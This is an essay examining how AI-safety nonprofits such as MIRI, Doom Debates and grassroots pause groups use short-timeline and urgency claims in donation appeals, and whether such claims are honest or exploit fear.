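# Urgency and Short-Timeline Claims in AI Risk Donation Appeals

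## What the appeals say and whom they ask

Nonprofits that work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence raise part of their money through public appeals. They post these on their own websites, in newsletters, and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, web forums whose readers have worried about AI for longer than most people. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where a gift or a career does the most good.) These groups most fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an earlier stage, when AI can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. Many in the field hold short timelines, meaning they think AGI or superintelligence will probably arrive within a few years.

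That belief changes how a request for money sounds. A food bank may be short of cash, but its staff don't tell donors that a catastrophe might leave no later time to give. Some people think a fundraiser who expects catastrophe soon has a duty to say so. Others suspect fundraisers of using the prospect of catastrophe to raise money. Judging either view requires knowing what fundraisers write and to whom.

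### Who asks, and who gives

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dates its work back to 2000. For about two decades its staff did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. They now mostly try to persuade the public and governments to stop the race to build it, as MIRI (2025) explained to its donors. Campaign groups came later. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how safety advocates worked for years inside AI companies, government and think tanks before groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI turned to protest. There are also media projects such as Doom Debates, a YouTube interview show, and training programmes such as AI Safety Camp, which gives newcomers a first research project to do remotely. PauseAI Global and PauseAI US split in 2026, acrimoniously according to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Thread 451* (2026), whose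 writer sides with the global group. Americans who want to support PauseAI now have to check which group is asking.

Most of these organisations also seek money from foundations, which offer much larger sums. Astral Codex Ten reported in September 2026 that Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, was offering up to $20 million in seed money to a single new AI safety organisation. Foundations also review applications before giving money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another big funder in this field, uses outside recommenders, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has been one three times. But in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that he could not seriously investigate every promising applicant, although he put in well over the required hours. He advised people giving a substantial sum to do research in proportion to it,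 and people giving a small sum to check only as much as was worth their time and not to hold out for a perfect choice.

That advice seems sensible. A small donor who follows it will often have little to go on besides the appeal, so the wording matters more to her than to a foundation that has many budgets to consult.

Organisations seek small gifts partly because some cannot accept certain institutional money. Astral Codex Ten told readers that institutions and billionaires had most of the obvious things covered, but that some partisan organisations, and especially candidates for office, faced this restriction and needed small donors. Small gifts can also bring in larger ones through matching grants, in which a funder promises to add to other people's gifts, usually up to a cap and for gifts made by a deadline. The response to an appeal can help an organisation plan. MIRI's leaders, for example,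 had changed strategy and did not know who would still fund their work, so they used the response to their 2025 drive to guide future plans.

Some individual donors give large sums. In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, Shapira (2026) broke down the gifts from the show's viewers. Seventy people had given a little over $200,000 in total. One gave $150,000, two others gave $35,000 together, and 49 gave $500 or less. The number of wealthy donors is about to grow. In *The Flood*, an essay on AI politics, Leicht expected employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich as their firms went public, and many of them care about AI safety. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. Some fundraisers already cater to wealthy donors. Lightcone Commons, a platform by the company that runs LessWrong, lets funders split the cost of a grant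 and defer to evaluators. Someone giving $50 would have little use for these features.

### Three claims that can come apart

A fundraiser who wants money now can make three different claims. A timeline claim is that dangerous AI may come soon. A window claim is that action or money will count for more now than later. A funding-gap claim is that the organisation itself needs a given sum by a given date. A well-written appeal connects the three (AI is close, so this is the moment, so please help us reach our target by December), and a reader who accepts the first may feel that she has accepted them all.

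A donor who accepts a short timeline hasn't yet established that her gift would help. If AGI arrives in two years, a group whose project needs four years to produce anything can't use her gift in time. For that group, the claim about the timeline is true, but the claim that there is a window in which her gift can help is false. Another group might be able to use the next two years very well but already have all the money it can spend.

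An appeal can also claim a funding gap without claiming that timelines are short. AI Safety Camp's organisers asked for $126,000 to cover the basic costs of a twelfth edition and up to $180,000 to plan further ahead. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would match gifts until 31 March 2026, with $50,000 of the match left. The organisers based their case on careers started and research produced, and did not mention when AGI might come. An older post about the programme was titled *this might be the last ai safety camp*, but it wasn't the last. That doesn't show the warning was false, because even a sincere funding-gap claim often looks wrong after donors respond and close the gap.

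*Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a window claim that has nothing to do with AI. On 1 December 2026, Mowshowitz passed on to his readers a letter from Jennifer Chen, who runs Balsa Research, a small policy nonprofit he founded. She was asking for $650,000 to campaign against the Jones Act, a century-old US law that reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels. The government had waived the law for petroleum products in March 2026, and the waiver was due to lapse in February 2027. Chen argued that this made it an unusually important time, because analysts could for once observe what foreign tankers did when the law let them in, and the data would be most useful while it was fresh. Readers who disagree with her about shipping can still understand why she thinks the timing matters.

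A fourth kind of sentence, very common in these appeals, is about how bad things will be if nobody acts and includes no date. A person can believe that "the default outcome is lethal," for example, and still expect superintelligence in 2060.

The claims also need different evidence. A donor can check a funding gap against the organisation's budget and reserves, if the organisation publishes them, and can compare a timeline claim with published forecasts. The window claim is the hardest to check, because it depends on whether this year really is a turning point and on how fast a given group can turn money into work. It is also the claim that the appeals below rely on most to persuade donors.

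### MIRI in 2015, 2024 and 2025

MIRI is a good case for sorting sentences because its staff have written to donors over a long period and through large changes in strategy.

Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, announced a five-week summer fundraising drive and told readers that it was "a critical moment" for the field. He wrote that most top researchers expected software to rival and surpass human intelligence "sometime this century", but he based the urgency on the field's recent momentum. In January 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico had brought safety researchers together with leading academics and industry teams, and within months there was an open letter, a grants programme backed by $10 million from Elon Musk, and a series of warnings from famous people. Soares feared that this momentum might dissipate within a few years, or go entirely into near-term problems such as drones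 and driverless cars. "Time is of the essence," he wrote, and he expected gifts made then to go much further than gifts made several years later.

He also gave a reason to start early that doesn't depend on any date. Superintelligence might follow human-level AI very quickly, so by the time it looked imminent there might be too little time to prepare.

Soares set out five targets for filling the funding gap and what MIRI could do with each. At $250,000 it could keep a year's funding in reserve and add one to three researchers, and at $6 million it could start a second research team alongside the first. MIRI offered no match because the large donors who would normally have provided matching funds were giving directly. The drive raised $631,957 from 263 people, an average of about $2,400, passing the second target ($500,000) but falling well short of the third ($1.5 million).

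By late 2024 MIRI's leaders had concluded that alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", at MIRI and everywhere else. The 2015 donors had paid to expand this research. Its slow progress doesn't refute Soares's window claim, since a dollar in 2015 may still have done more than a dollar in 2019. MIRI told readers that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

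In the same update, MIRI wrote, "We aren't in urgent need of more funds". It had planned a formal fundraiser that year, its first since 2019, but spending was lower than expected and the stock market did well, so it would end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. MIRI still welcomed gifts and said they might be especially useful over the next few months, because they would show how much support the new strategy could attract. When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the post gave donors little reason to choose MIRI, a member of its communications team replied that it was reasonable to wait for a proper call for funds the following year.

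One organisation thought extinction was extremely likely but told people they could hold on to their money. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that alarm leads directly to requests for donations, although it is only one update, from a group with an unusually comfortable financial reserve.

MIRI made its formal appeal in December 2025, with a target of $6 million and a stretch target of $10 million. The $6 million consisted of $4.4 million from donors and a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which MIRI would receive only to the extent that other gifts matched it. The drive closed at midnight on 31 December.

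MIRI explains the $6 million figure in its appeal. It prefers to hold two years of spending, which came to $16 million because it expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, with a wide margin of error. It expected to finish 2025 with $10 million, leaving a gap of $6 million. At $8 million a year, $10 million lasts fifteen months, so the organisation was in no danger of closing, and its staff didn't suggest otherwise. Its growth depended on how much it raised. Staff could not yet say whether they would hire one or two more people for communications or many more.

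Most of what changed between the two years was the reserve, which fell from $16 million to a projected $10 million. The estimate of the danger was about as grim in both. The staff added that the next few years "may be an especially important window of opportunity", citing Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, more productive meetings with policymakers, and a press that now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. These are reasons to think people are listening, rather than evidence of how soon AI will arrive, and the appeal gives no year for dangerous AI.

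The window claims in the 2015 and 2025 drives are similar: the field has just gained attention, the next few years will decide whether that attention comes to anything, and money given now counts for more. Attention did grow a great deal between the two drives, and the aim changed from a research field to an international halt. Both claims could be right, but someone who has been on the mailing list for the whole decade has read much the same argument twice.

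### Doom Debates and the grassroots groups

Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates and earns his living from another business, wrote a much more alarmed appeal. He asked readers whether they wanted their families to go on living "through these next 10-20 years and beyond", said that AI "may soon" cause human extinction, and described the show's goal as getting the average person to see superintelligence as an imminent threat. He was open about trying to create urgency because, in his view, surveys already showed that people were worried but not alarmed.

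He chose 10 to 20 years as a period in which readers could picture their children, so strictly speaking it is not a forecast. But it is the nearest thing to a date for catastrophe in his appeal, and it fits poorly with "imminent", a word most people would not use for something that might be two decades away.

Shapira gave donors a specific reason to give now. He said his show's audience was already doubling every three months without much marketing, and that paid marketing would "pull forward" viewers the show would eventually get anyway. If that is right, the value of a donation depends heavily on the timeline. Reaching the same viewers a year sooner is worth little if superintelligence is thirty years away, but might be worth a lot if it is three years away. The window claim in this appeal therefore depends on the timeline claim, which wasn't true of MIRI's 2015 drive.

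On the show's own needs he was specific. Costs ran to about $200,000 a year, a gift of $1,000 made the giver a "Mission Partner" with access to a private channel and monthly meetings, and he thought the next million dollars would all be well spent. He set no deadline. In the newer appeal of 2026 Shapira opened in a different key, with the show's need for support "right now in particular", and listed $150,000 a year in production costs, of which $120,000 was a producer's salary. He promised to take no income from the show himself through 2027. That autumn he was still linking to the Mission Partner scheme under new episodes, for example Shapira, in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*

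Vael Gates, who founded the advocacy group Humans in Control and has since left full-time grassroots work, uses the shortest unit of time in any of these requests. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a roundup of such groups published on 25 November 2026, Gates (2026) wrote that the window for slowing AI down was "likely short", that too few people were acting on that, and that more funding would be useful "in terms of weeks, not months". Gates did not give a year for the window or a single figure for the need. Gates also wrote that grassroots groups as a whole have had much less funding than the rest of the AI safety field, both as 501(c)(3) charities, to which Americans can make tax-deductible gifts, and as 501(c)(4) organisations, which may lobby more freely. Gates added that lack of money can lead an organisation to think small and so fail to act when it could.

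Part of the case for giving quickly is that grassroots work takes time, as Gates wrote, and so does moving money and turning it into results. These delays also weaken the case for giving if the window is as short as Gates fears, because money that needs a year to take effect is of little use in a six-month window.

Gates acknowledged that the groups themselves wrote most of the summaries and that nobody independently verified the claims. The roundup's main claim, that no one is funding the grassroots and that few people know it, also seems to conflict with the statement on Astral Codex Ten two months earlier that institutions and billionaires were covering most of the obvious things. Both may be true, since "most" leaves room for exceptions, campaign groups are a plausible one, and the blogger admitted to having no good list of where small donors were needed. Mowshowitz's experience gives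 some support to the view that good projects are short of money. He struggled to find worthy applicants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, but by 2025 many worthy applicants were growing beyond what the fund could support. He was writing about applicants of all kinds, though, and a shortage across the field is weak evidence about any particular protest group.

### Which appeals name a year

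Sorted by claim, the wording comes out like this.

| Appeal | Timeline claim | Window claim | Funding-gap claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, MIRI, summer 2015 | "sometime this century" | momentum may fade within a few years | five targets, $250,000 to $6M; no match |
| MIRI, late 2024 | none; catastrophe "extremely likely" without a halt | gifts in the next few months help planning | no urgent need; $16M in reserve |
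| MIRI, December 2025 | none; "default outcome" lethal | next few years "may be" especially important | $6M by 31 December; $10M in reserve |
| Shapira, Doom Debates, earlier appeal | "may soon"; "next 10-20 years" | "while there's still time" | about $200,000 a year; no deadline |
| AI Safety Camp, to March 2026 | none | none | $126,000 to $180,000; match until 31 March |
| Gates, November 2026 | no year given for the window | "likely short" | "weeks, not months"; no single sum |
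| Mowshowitz, for Balsa, December 2026 | not about AI | shipping waiver, due to end February 2027 | $650,000 |

Funders and governments set the exact dates in the table. The deadlines of 31 December for MIRI and 31 March for AI Safety Camp were conditions of their donation matches, and February 2027 is when a waiver expires. When fundraisers write about AI itself, they say "soon", "the next few years" or "this century".

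People in the same circles do name years when they ask for something other than money. Luisa Rodriguez hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers. On 30 November 2026, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez (2026) told listeners who already expected superintelligence within a year or two that the coming year could be the last in which most of them might make a difference. She said that if AI soon matched the best human researchers, the world could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, though such predictions were hard and there might turn out to be more time. She asked people to change jobs, a far larger request than a donation, and said that she used to hedge on that advice but no longer would. Five days earlier, 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* had urged people who couldn't switch careers to talk candidly to friends and family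 "while there's still time", but it didn't name a year.

In the autumn of 2026, MIRI likewise asked the public for attention and sign-ups. Astral Codex Ten pointed readers to a pledge under which MIRI would hold a march on Washington if 100,000 people signed up. In November, MIRI launched an advertising campaign about extinction risk, with plans for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong user rcc (2026) objected that the campaign's film neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it would kill anyone.

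IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) reported in October that Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, told an interviewer there was a more than 50 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade. It also reported that he had paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years. MIRI's 2025 appeal contains no dated claim of this kind, and Soares wrote "sometime this century" to donors in 2015.

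## The case for telling donors that time is short

Defenders of urgent appeals argue from honesty. Several people supply pieces of the argument, most of them while writing about something other than donations. Put together, it goes like this:

1. The fundraiser has looked at the evidence and believes that dangerous AI could arrive within years.
2. That belief matters to someone deciding whether to give, and when.
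3. A donor who never hears it, or hears a softened version, gets a false picture of why the organisation wants her money.
4. So the fundraiser should tell her.

In late 2026, a fundraiser who believes time is short can point to respected experts who agree. Paul Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to 80,000 Hours in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). In November he gave three public lectures on the danger from AI and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Patel's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence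 able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz also reported that Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Donors should also hear that the first estimate implies a 2 in 3 chance that such superintelligence will not arrive within the year.

Rodriguez (2026) used a calculation to show her listeners why the amount of time left matters. It came from Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on projects meant for the case where little time is left. If changing careers takes three months, a year leaves nine useful months, and someone who waits a month loses more than a tenth of them. If there are twenty years, waiting a month uses up less than half of one per cent of the useful time. Rodriguez was asking people to change careers, not to donate, but the same calculation applies to a charity that needs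 three months to turn a gift into work. Donors can't do that calculation unless the charity tells them how much time it thinks is left.

### What softening hides

In its 2025 appeal to donors, MIRI reprinted a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They added, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Yudkowsky and Soares were candid there about how bad things could get but gave no date, and the case for telling donors that time is short also requires candour about timing.

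Soares defended blunt speech in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an essay published a few months before the book. He thinks many people who fear superintelligence, especially in Washington, talk about smaller dangers because they expect those to sound more acceptable. He described a dinner with an elected official where the boldest concern the other guests raised was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was the bigger worry, and that it could start in as little as three years.

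His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to say openly that AI threatened extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares's who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too mild to make sense. He wrote that people who really thought everyone was going to die would hardly ask for annual paperwork, and that listeners notice when a proposal doesn't fit the fear behind it. He admitted that the evidence fitted both views.

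The same mismatch can occur in a donation appeal. Suppose a charity's staff want to stop the race to superintelligence, but they write to donors about AI helping terrorists make bioweapons because that sounds less strange. A donor who cares about bioweapons may then pay for work she never meant to support. She has been misled about how her money is used, even though nobody frightened her. This seems to me the hardest part of the defenders' case to answer, and it applies to timelines too. A charity that plans all its work around a two-year horizon is doing something quite different from one building an institution to last, and donors should know which they are funding.

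Soares also claims that candour works, but his evidence is thinner. He and Yudkowsky had asked people to endorse their book. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one cited a lack of time. Most celebrities didn't answer cold emails, and most people in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book in private. Soares listed these gaps himself. Book endorsements are weak evidence of how strangers respond to a request for money, and the essay itself makes a request, since it ends by asking readers to pre-order the book.

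Some campaigning experience also supports this. A commenter on the essay who had spent about a year at PauseAI Global described trying to recruit people over other grievances first, hoping they would come to care about extinction later. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, and nobody took it up. This is one anecdote, and the artists may have had other reasons to stay away.

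In the LessWrong discussion of Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one critic doubted that a tougher SB 1047 would have won over anyone who opposed the milder one. Soares replied that, as far as he remembered, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. By his own account, then, candour can have drawbacks, but this doesn't weaken the argument from honesty, which doesn't depend on the truth being popular.

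He also made clear that he meant courage about what to say, and that a speaker can be as polite as she likes. Among his sample sentences, he approved of telling someone that, on the speaker's own model, superintelligence is their most likely cause of death. He disapproved of saying that even a tiny chance deserves attention because the stakes are so high, when the speaker thinks the chance is large. Another reader noticed that the approved sentences all use "I" and leave the listener free to disagree, while the others push for agreement. Fundraisers could follow the approved sentences, since "We think this, and here is why" gives a donor more room to disagree than "we can all agree".

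### Rodriguez on hedging

Rodriguez used to answer "Yeah, maybe" when people asked whether they should move into AI safety. Many of them were already doing important work, such as saving children's lives. She stopped hedging because she no longer saw much uncertainty about what most needed doing.

Rodriguez believes that we *might* only get a year, and she thinks that possibility is enough to justify changing jobs now. These views are consistent, just as a person can be unsure whether a house will flood and still be quite sure that the owner should buy insurance. But a listener can easily mistake her confidence in the advice for confidence in the forecast, and conclude that she expects the world to end in 2027.

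She also disclosed facts that weakened her pitch. She told listeners that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders and pays for some of the groups she was recommending. She said that many people who try to switch give up once they see the work involved, and that some applicants would hear nothing back. People asking for donations could be as frank about their odds of success.

### The comparison with defence

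When a critic on LessWrong complained that the AI risk field frightens people into giving money, a commenter defended the field by comparing it with the military. If $0.1 billion a year is too much to spend on AI risk, he asked, should the United States cut its $800 billion defence budget by 99 per cent? The critic said no, and replied that he had never objected to the amount but worried about what fear does to a movement that depends on it.

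The commenter made a better argument in his next reply. He wrote that a typical AI safety organisation argues soberly that reducing this risk is urgent and good value, without trying to terrify anyone, and that armed forces justify themselves the same way. The comparison has some merit. Countries pay for defence against wars that may never come, and few people think a general is running a scam because she can't name the year of the next one. It would be a double standard to require AI safety charities to have a confirmed date before they call something urgent.

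But a defence budget passes through a legislature, whose members can question the generals, see intelligence reports and order audits. Taxpayers can vote against the people who approved it. A small donor often has only the appeal to go on. So the comparison supports the view that it is legitimate to ask for money to counter an uncertain threat, but it also suggests how much checking such requests usually get.

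It is harder to accept the commenter's claim that the typical organisation doesn't tell people that they and their families will die. MIRI reprinted a passage for donors that says everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods, and Shapira asked readers whether they wanted their families to go on living. Defenders can say that an appeal is sober, or they can say with Soares that it is alarming because the facts are, but they can't say both about the same appeal.

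### Where sincerity falls short

Suppose the fundraiser means every word. The Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them, and sends it to sea full of emigrants. It sinks. Clifford thought that the owner was guilty even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. A fundraiser who picked up "a year or two" from a few podcasts and repeated it to 10,000 subscribers would be in a similar position. (What the law makes of a sincere false belief is a separate matter.)

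Few fundraisers can judge AI timelines for themselves. Rodriguez follows the subject for a living and says that she can barely keep up. Most people in her position must rely on other people's views, which is fine if they say whose and choose fairly. Rodriguez named Patel as a source. She said that earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and that lately he had suggested AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of months. A listener can look that up, but it is much harder to notice the people who didn't change their minds. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) lists twelve newsletter pieces from 24 September to 30 November, and none of the headlines is about anyone becoming less worried. Perhaps nobody prominent had, but a subscriber can't tell.

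Readers challenge some of these claims on open forums. In the thread under his essay, Soares wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the issue thought the chance of danger was very small. One reader named a well-known sceptic who he recalled had put the chance of doom at around 1 per cent, and another said he had met others like that. Soares answered that he had allowed for exceptions. Readers of the thread saw both the claim and the challenge, whereas people who get an appeal by email normally see only the claim.

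A fundraiser can also state a real belief more strongly than she holds it. Soares discussed a version of this. He thinks people who worry about AI sound vague when an official asks how bad things are, because they argue over whether the chance of catastrophe is nearer 25 per cent or 90 per cent. He would have them start from their shared view that the race is reckless. One commenter who takes the 25 per cent view replied that he couldn't honestly say the race was ridiculous and should stop, because some ways of stopping it would make things worse. He drew a comparison with people in Iran who confidently wanted the Shah's regime gone and did not get what they had hoped for afterwards.

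Speaking from common ground works for a general verdict but not for a date, since a donor who gives because she thinks there are two years left is relying on the number that people disagree about. Vague words can exaggerate as well as soften. Soares complained that a phrase like "mitigate extreme risks" lets a speaker treat the risks as tiny one day and large the next. Shapira's appeal used "soon" and "imminent", which have the same fault.

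A donor can learn almost nothing about whether AGI is near from agreement among a charity's staff if the charity hires people who already believe it is. Suppose 1,000 thoughtful people look into AI timelines and 50 conclude that AGI will probably arrive within three years. A charity founded on that belief hires ten of the 50. All ten are sincere and agree, but they would agree just as much if 500 of the 1,000 had reached the same conclusion, or only ten.

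People who work on AI risk tend to believe in it, as people who work on earthquake safety tend to believe in earthquakes, but this selection doesn't show that they are wrong. A donor should look at the reasons they give and consider what people with no stake in the conclusion think. People who changed their minds are useful witnesses, though a headline can overstate the change. 80,000 Hours presented Christiano as a careful thinker who had "finally" sounded the alarm, while Mowshowitz noted that Christiano's picture of the danger was, apart from the timing, close to what he might have said in 2016.

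Selection effects also distort what donors hear from AI company staff, in more than one direction. Mowshowitz reported that Robert O'Callahan had resigned from Google because his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Giving up a job is good evidence of sincerity. But people who aren't worried have no reason to resign and announce it, so public resignations make the worry look more common than it is. Mowshowitz also says that mainly workplace culture discourages current employees from discussing extinction, which would hide some of the worry. A donor reading resignation letters can't easily tell which effect is larger.

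### What honest urgency would require

If the argument for urgent appeals rests on honesty, fundraisers need not only to be sincere but also to state a probability and define what they are predicting. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. Someone with exactly those beliefs could truthfully write either "AGI could be here by 2027" or "AGI probably won't be here by 2027". Donors would react very differently to the two sentences, and they need the probability to judge how much weight to give either.

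The number changes what a donor should do. Zabel's calculation can be repeated for a donor who thinks there is a 1 in 3 chance of having one year and a 2 in 3 chance of having ten. If every month is worth the same, she can expect 81 useful months on average. A month's delay loses her a little over 1 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent if she were sure of having only one year. She may have good reasons to value the early months more highly, but then the appeal should give those reasons, because the case for urgency depends mostly on them.

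Some fundraisers will object that numbers put people off or suggest a precision nobody has. Giving a range would avoid the false precision. As for putting people off, Soares is probably right that an official who hears only "somewhere between 25 and 90 per cent" will come away with nothing, but a written appeal has room for a fundraiser to say both that the race is reckless and what she thinks the odds are.

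The message should also be the same in private and in public. Soares's test is whether a speaker has communicated the core of the situation, and how dire it is, as she sees it. For a charity, this means that the timeline in a mailing should be neither more nor less alarming than the one its staff give big funders, journalists and each other. By this test MIRI's practice looks incomplete, since its president gave an interviewer his odds of extinction within a decade and its appeal gave donors no date. MIRI's staff may disagree about dates, and their case for a halt doesn't depend on one, which may explain the omission. Still, a donor deciding when to give would want to know what the president thinks.

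A charity that writes its own appeals is free to meet this standard, but some people aren't. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse kept her opinions to herself during her year as digital communications officer at the UK AI Security Institute because she was a civil servant. She then left to speak her mind, as she and Shapira (2026) discussed in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*

Honest claims of urgency also have to change when the evidence does. Rodriguez changed her advice and told people why, but we don't yet know whether she would do the same if the news went the other way. It would help if fundraisers said in advance what evidence would make their appeals less urgent. Astral Codex Ten's writer listed reasons why AGI might come later than he expects, including a shortage of computing power around 2028 and the possibility that AI can't learn continuously on the job. Donors can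 check both later. Organisations also have to revise their claims about their own work. In her December letter for Balsa Research, Chen told donors that about $60,000 spent on academic research had produced no meaningful results so far, and that she should have hired someone in Washington sooner. Mowshowitz published both admissions alongside her request for money.

The most expensive requirement for a charity is to tell donors when it doesn't need their money. MIRI did so in 2024, and large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had let it go six years without a fundraiser, which makes its 2025 request easier to believe. MIRI also posted the result at the top of the 2025 appeal, reporting that it had raised just over $1.8 million against a target of $6 million. At its planned budget, it would have started 2026 with enough money for roughly eighteen to twenty months, depending on whether the $1.8 million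 includes matching money. Because the result is public, donors who read the next appeal can ask what the shortfall prevented.

Balsa's letter is a useful model here as well, because Chen named an upper limit. She wrote that $250,000 would keep the group running mostly as it was, with an added editor, and that $650,000 would fund as much growth as she thought realistic in a year. Beyond that sum, a reader could reasonably give elsewhere. Rodriguez told her listeners that serious money was already waiting for good AI safety projects and that most organisations were short of the right people instead. It's unusual to hear this from an advocate who thinks there may be only a year left. Donors would learn a lot if fundraisers told them whether their own organisation was short of money or people.

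KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, and that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, since global health and animal charities are hoping for it too. In appeals sent in December 2026, a charity that expects a share should tell small donors so and explain what a gift now would pay for that can't wait until the spring.

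## The charge that fear is being used to raise money

Two groups that agree on little else make this charge. One is made up of people who have spent years in the AI safety movement and worry about AI themselves, but think the movement has treated its own supporters badly. The other includes technology writers and allies of the AI industry who think the danger is overblown, some of whom think that rich donors paid to spread the fear. A good answer to one group may not satisfy the other.

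### Critics inside the movement

Michael Smith, who posts on LessWrong as Valentine, helped found the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that grew out of MIRI and ran workshops on clear thinking. In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Valentine wrote that the AI risk community around LessWrong had followed basically the same strategy of frightening people into action for about two decades. The action was usually giving money or finding ways to frighten more people, and sometimes going into alignment research.

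He compared a house on fire with one sinking into quicksand over several decades. People in the burning house should be alarmed, because they can do something about it in the next minute. In the sinking house alarm does harm, because nobody can stay ready to fight or flee for decades. The people inside end up exhausted and scared, and in as much danger as before.

Part of Valentine's criticism depends on a forecast, because someone who thinks superintelligence is two years away would consider the emergency real. But he also wrote that people burn out when a problem seems dire and nothing they do visibly affects it, and that could happen whether or not the emergency is real.

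He said he had seen this strategy lead to thinking that the ends justify the means, to contempt for outsiders, and to "deceit about what projects are actually for", and he included his own past conduct in this criticism. The deceit matters most to a donor, since it would mean that her money had gone to something she didn't choose. But he gave no example, so a reader can't tell how bad the deceit was or whether it ever involved a donation appeal.

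Valentine remembered the movement as more hopeful when he joined in 2011, and said people came partly because they were excited about what they might achieve together. MIRI, then under another name, was so busy with its summer programmes that it did little research, and some big donors were annoyed that their money wasn't visibly going to the mathematical work its founder advocated. So donors can feel misled even when nobody has frightened them.

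He thought the concern about AI was real, had pre-ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and supported the efforts then under way. He asked only that people reconsider in 2028 if little had changed. He also suggested that some people in the movement might be expressing a very early emotional injury as a belief about the end of the world, though he admitted that he didn't know whether this was so and that it would be hard to disprove. Even if he was right about why some people are drawn to the belief, it could still be true.

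In 2019 a writer on LessWrong argued that funding rewards short AI timelines. To justify a large sum, a project's leader has to claim the project is worth that much, and work on AI is worth more if powerful AI is possible soon. The writer's example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave it 1.3 billion euros, but by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. The writer blamed motivated reasoning and didn't think that most people with short timelines were consciously lying.

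The same writer described an AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably come within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help someone build it sooner. A colleague called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. The organisation may have been honest, but donors can't check a forecast if the reasons for it are secret.

Rewarding charities for forecasting short timelines could distort what donors hear even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten charities have forecasts ranging from three years to thirty, and donors give a little more to those with shorter ones. After a few years those charities have more staff and send more letters, so donors hear mostly from them, even though nobody has changed their forecast.

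Some readers of the 2019 essay objected that incentives also push the other way. One said he could imagine an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. Another pointed out that many AI researchers feared losing their funding if the hype collapsed, so they preferred to sound cautious. A third replied that nonprofits and academics have even more reason than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous, because danger makes their advice more valuable.

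Six years later, one participant returned to the thread and said they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that others underrated it. The forecast that had seemed suspicious in 2019 would now look fairly cautious within the field. In a February 2026 survey of 59 people at a summit for AI safety leaders, the median forecast gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033. The respondents belong to the movement whose judgement is in question, so their answers don't prove the critic wrong, but an incentive to be biased doesn't show how far off a forecast is.

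### Critics outside it

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture. She had mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it, and had traced much of their money to a few donors in the effective altruism movement. She estimated that these donors had given more than $1 billion in total, most of it from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. She described the movement as "top down" rather than grassroots.

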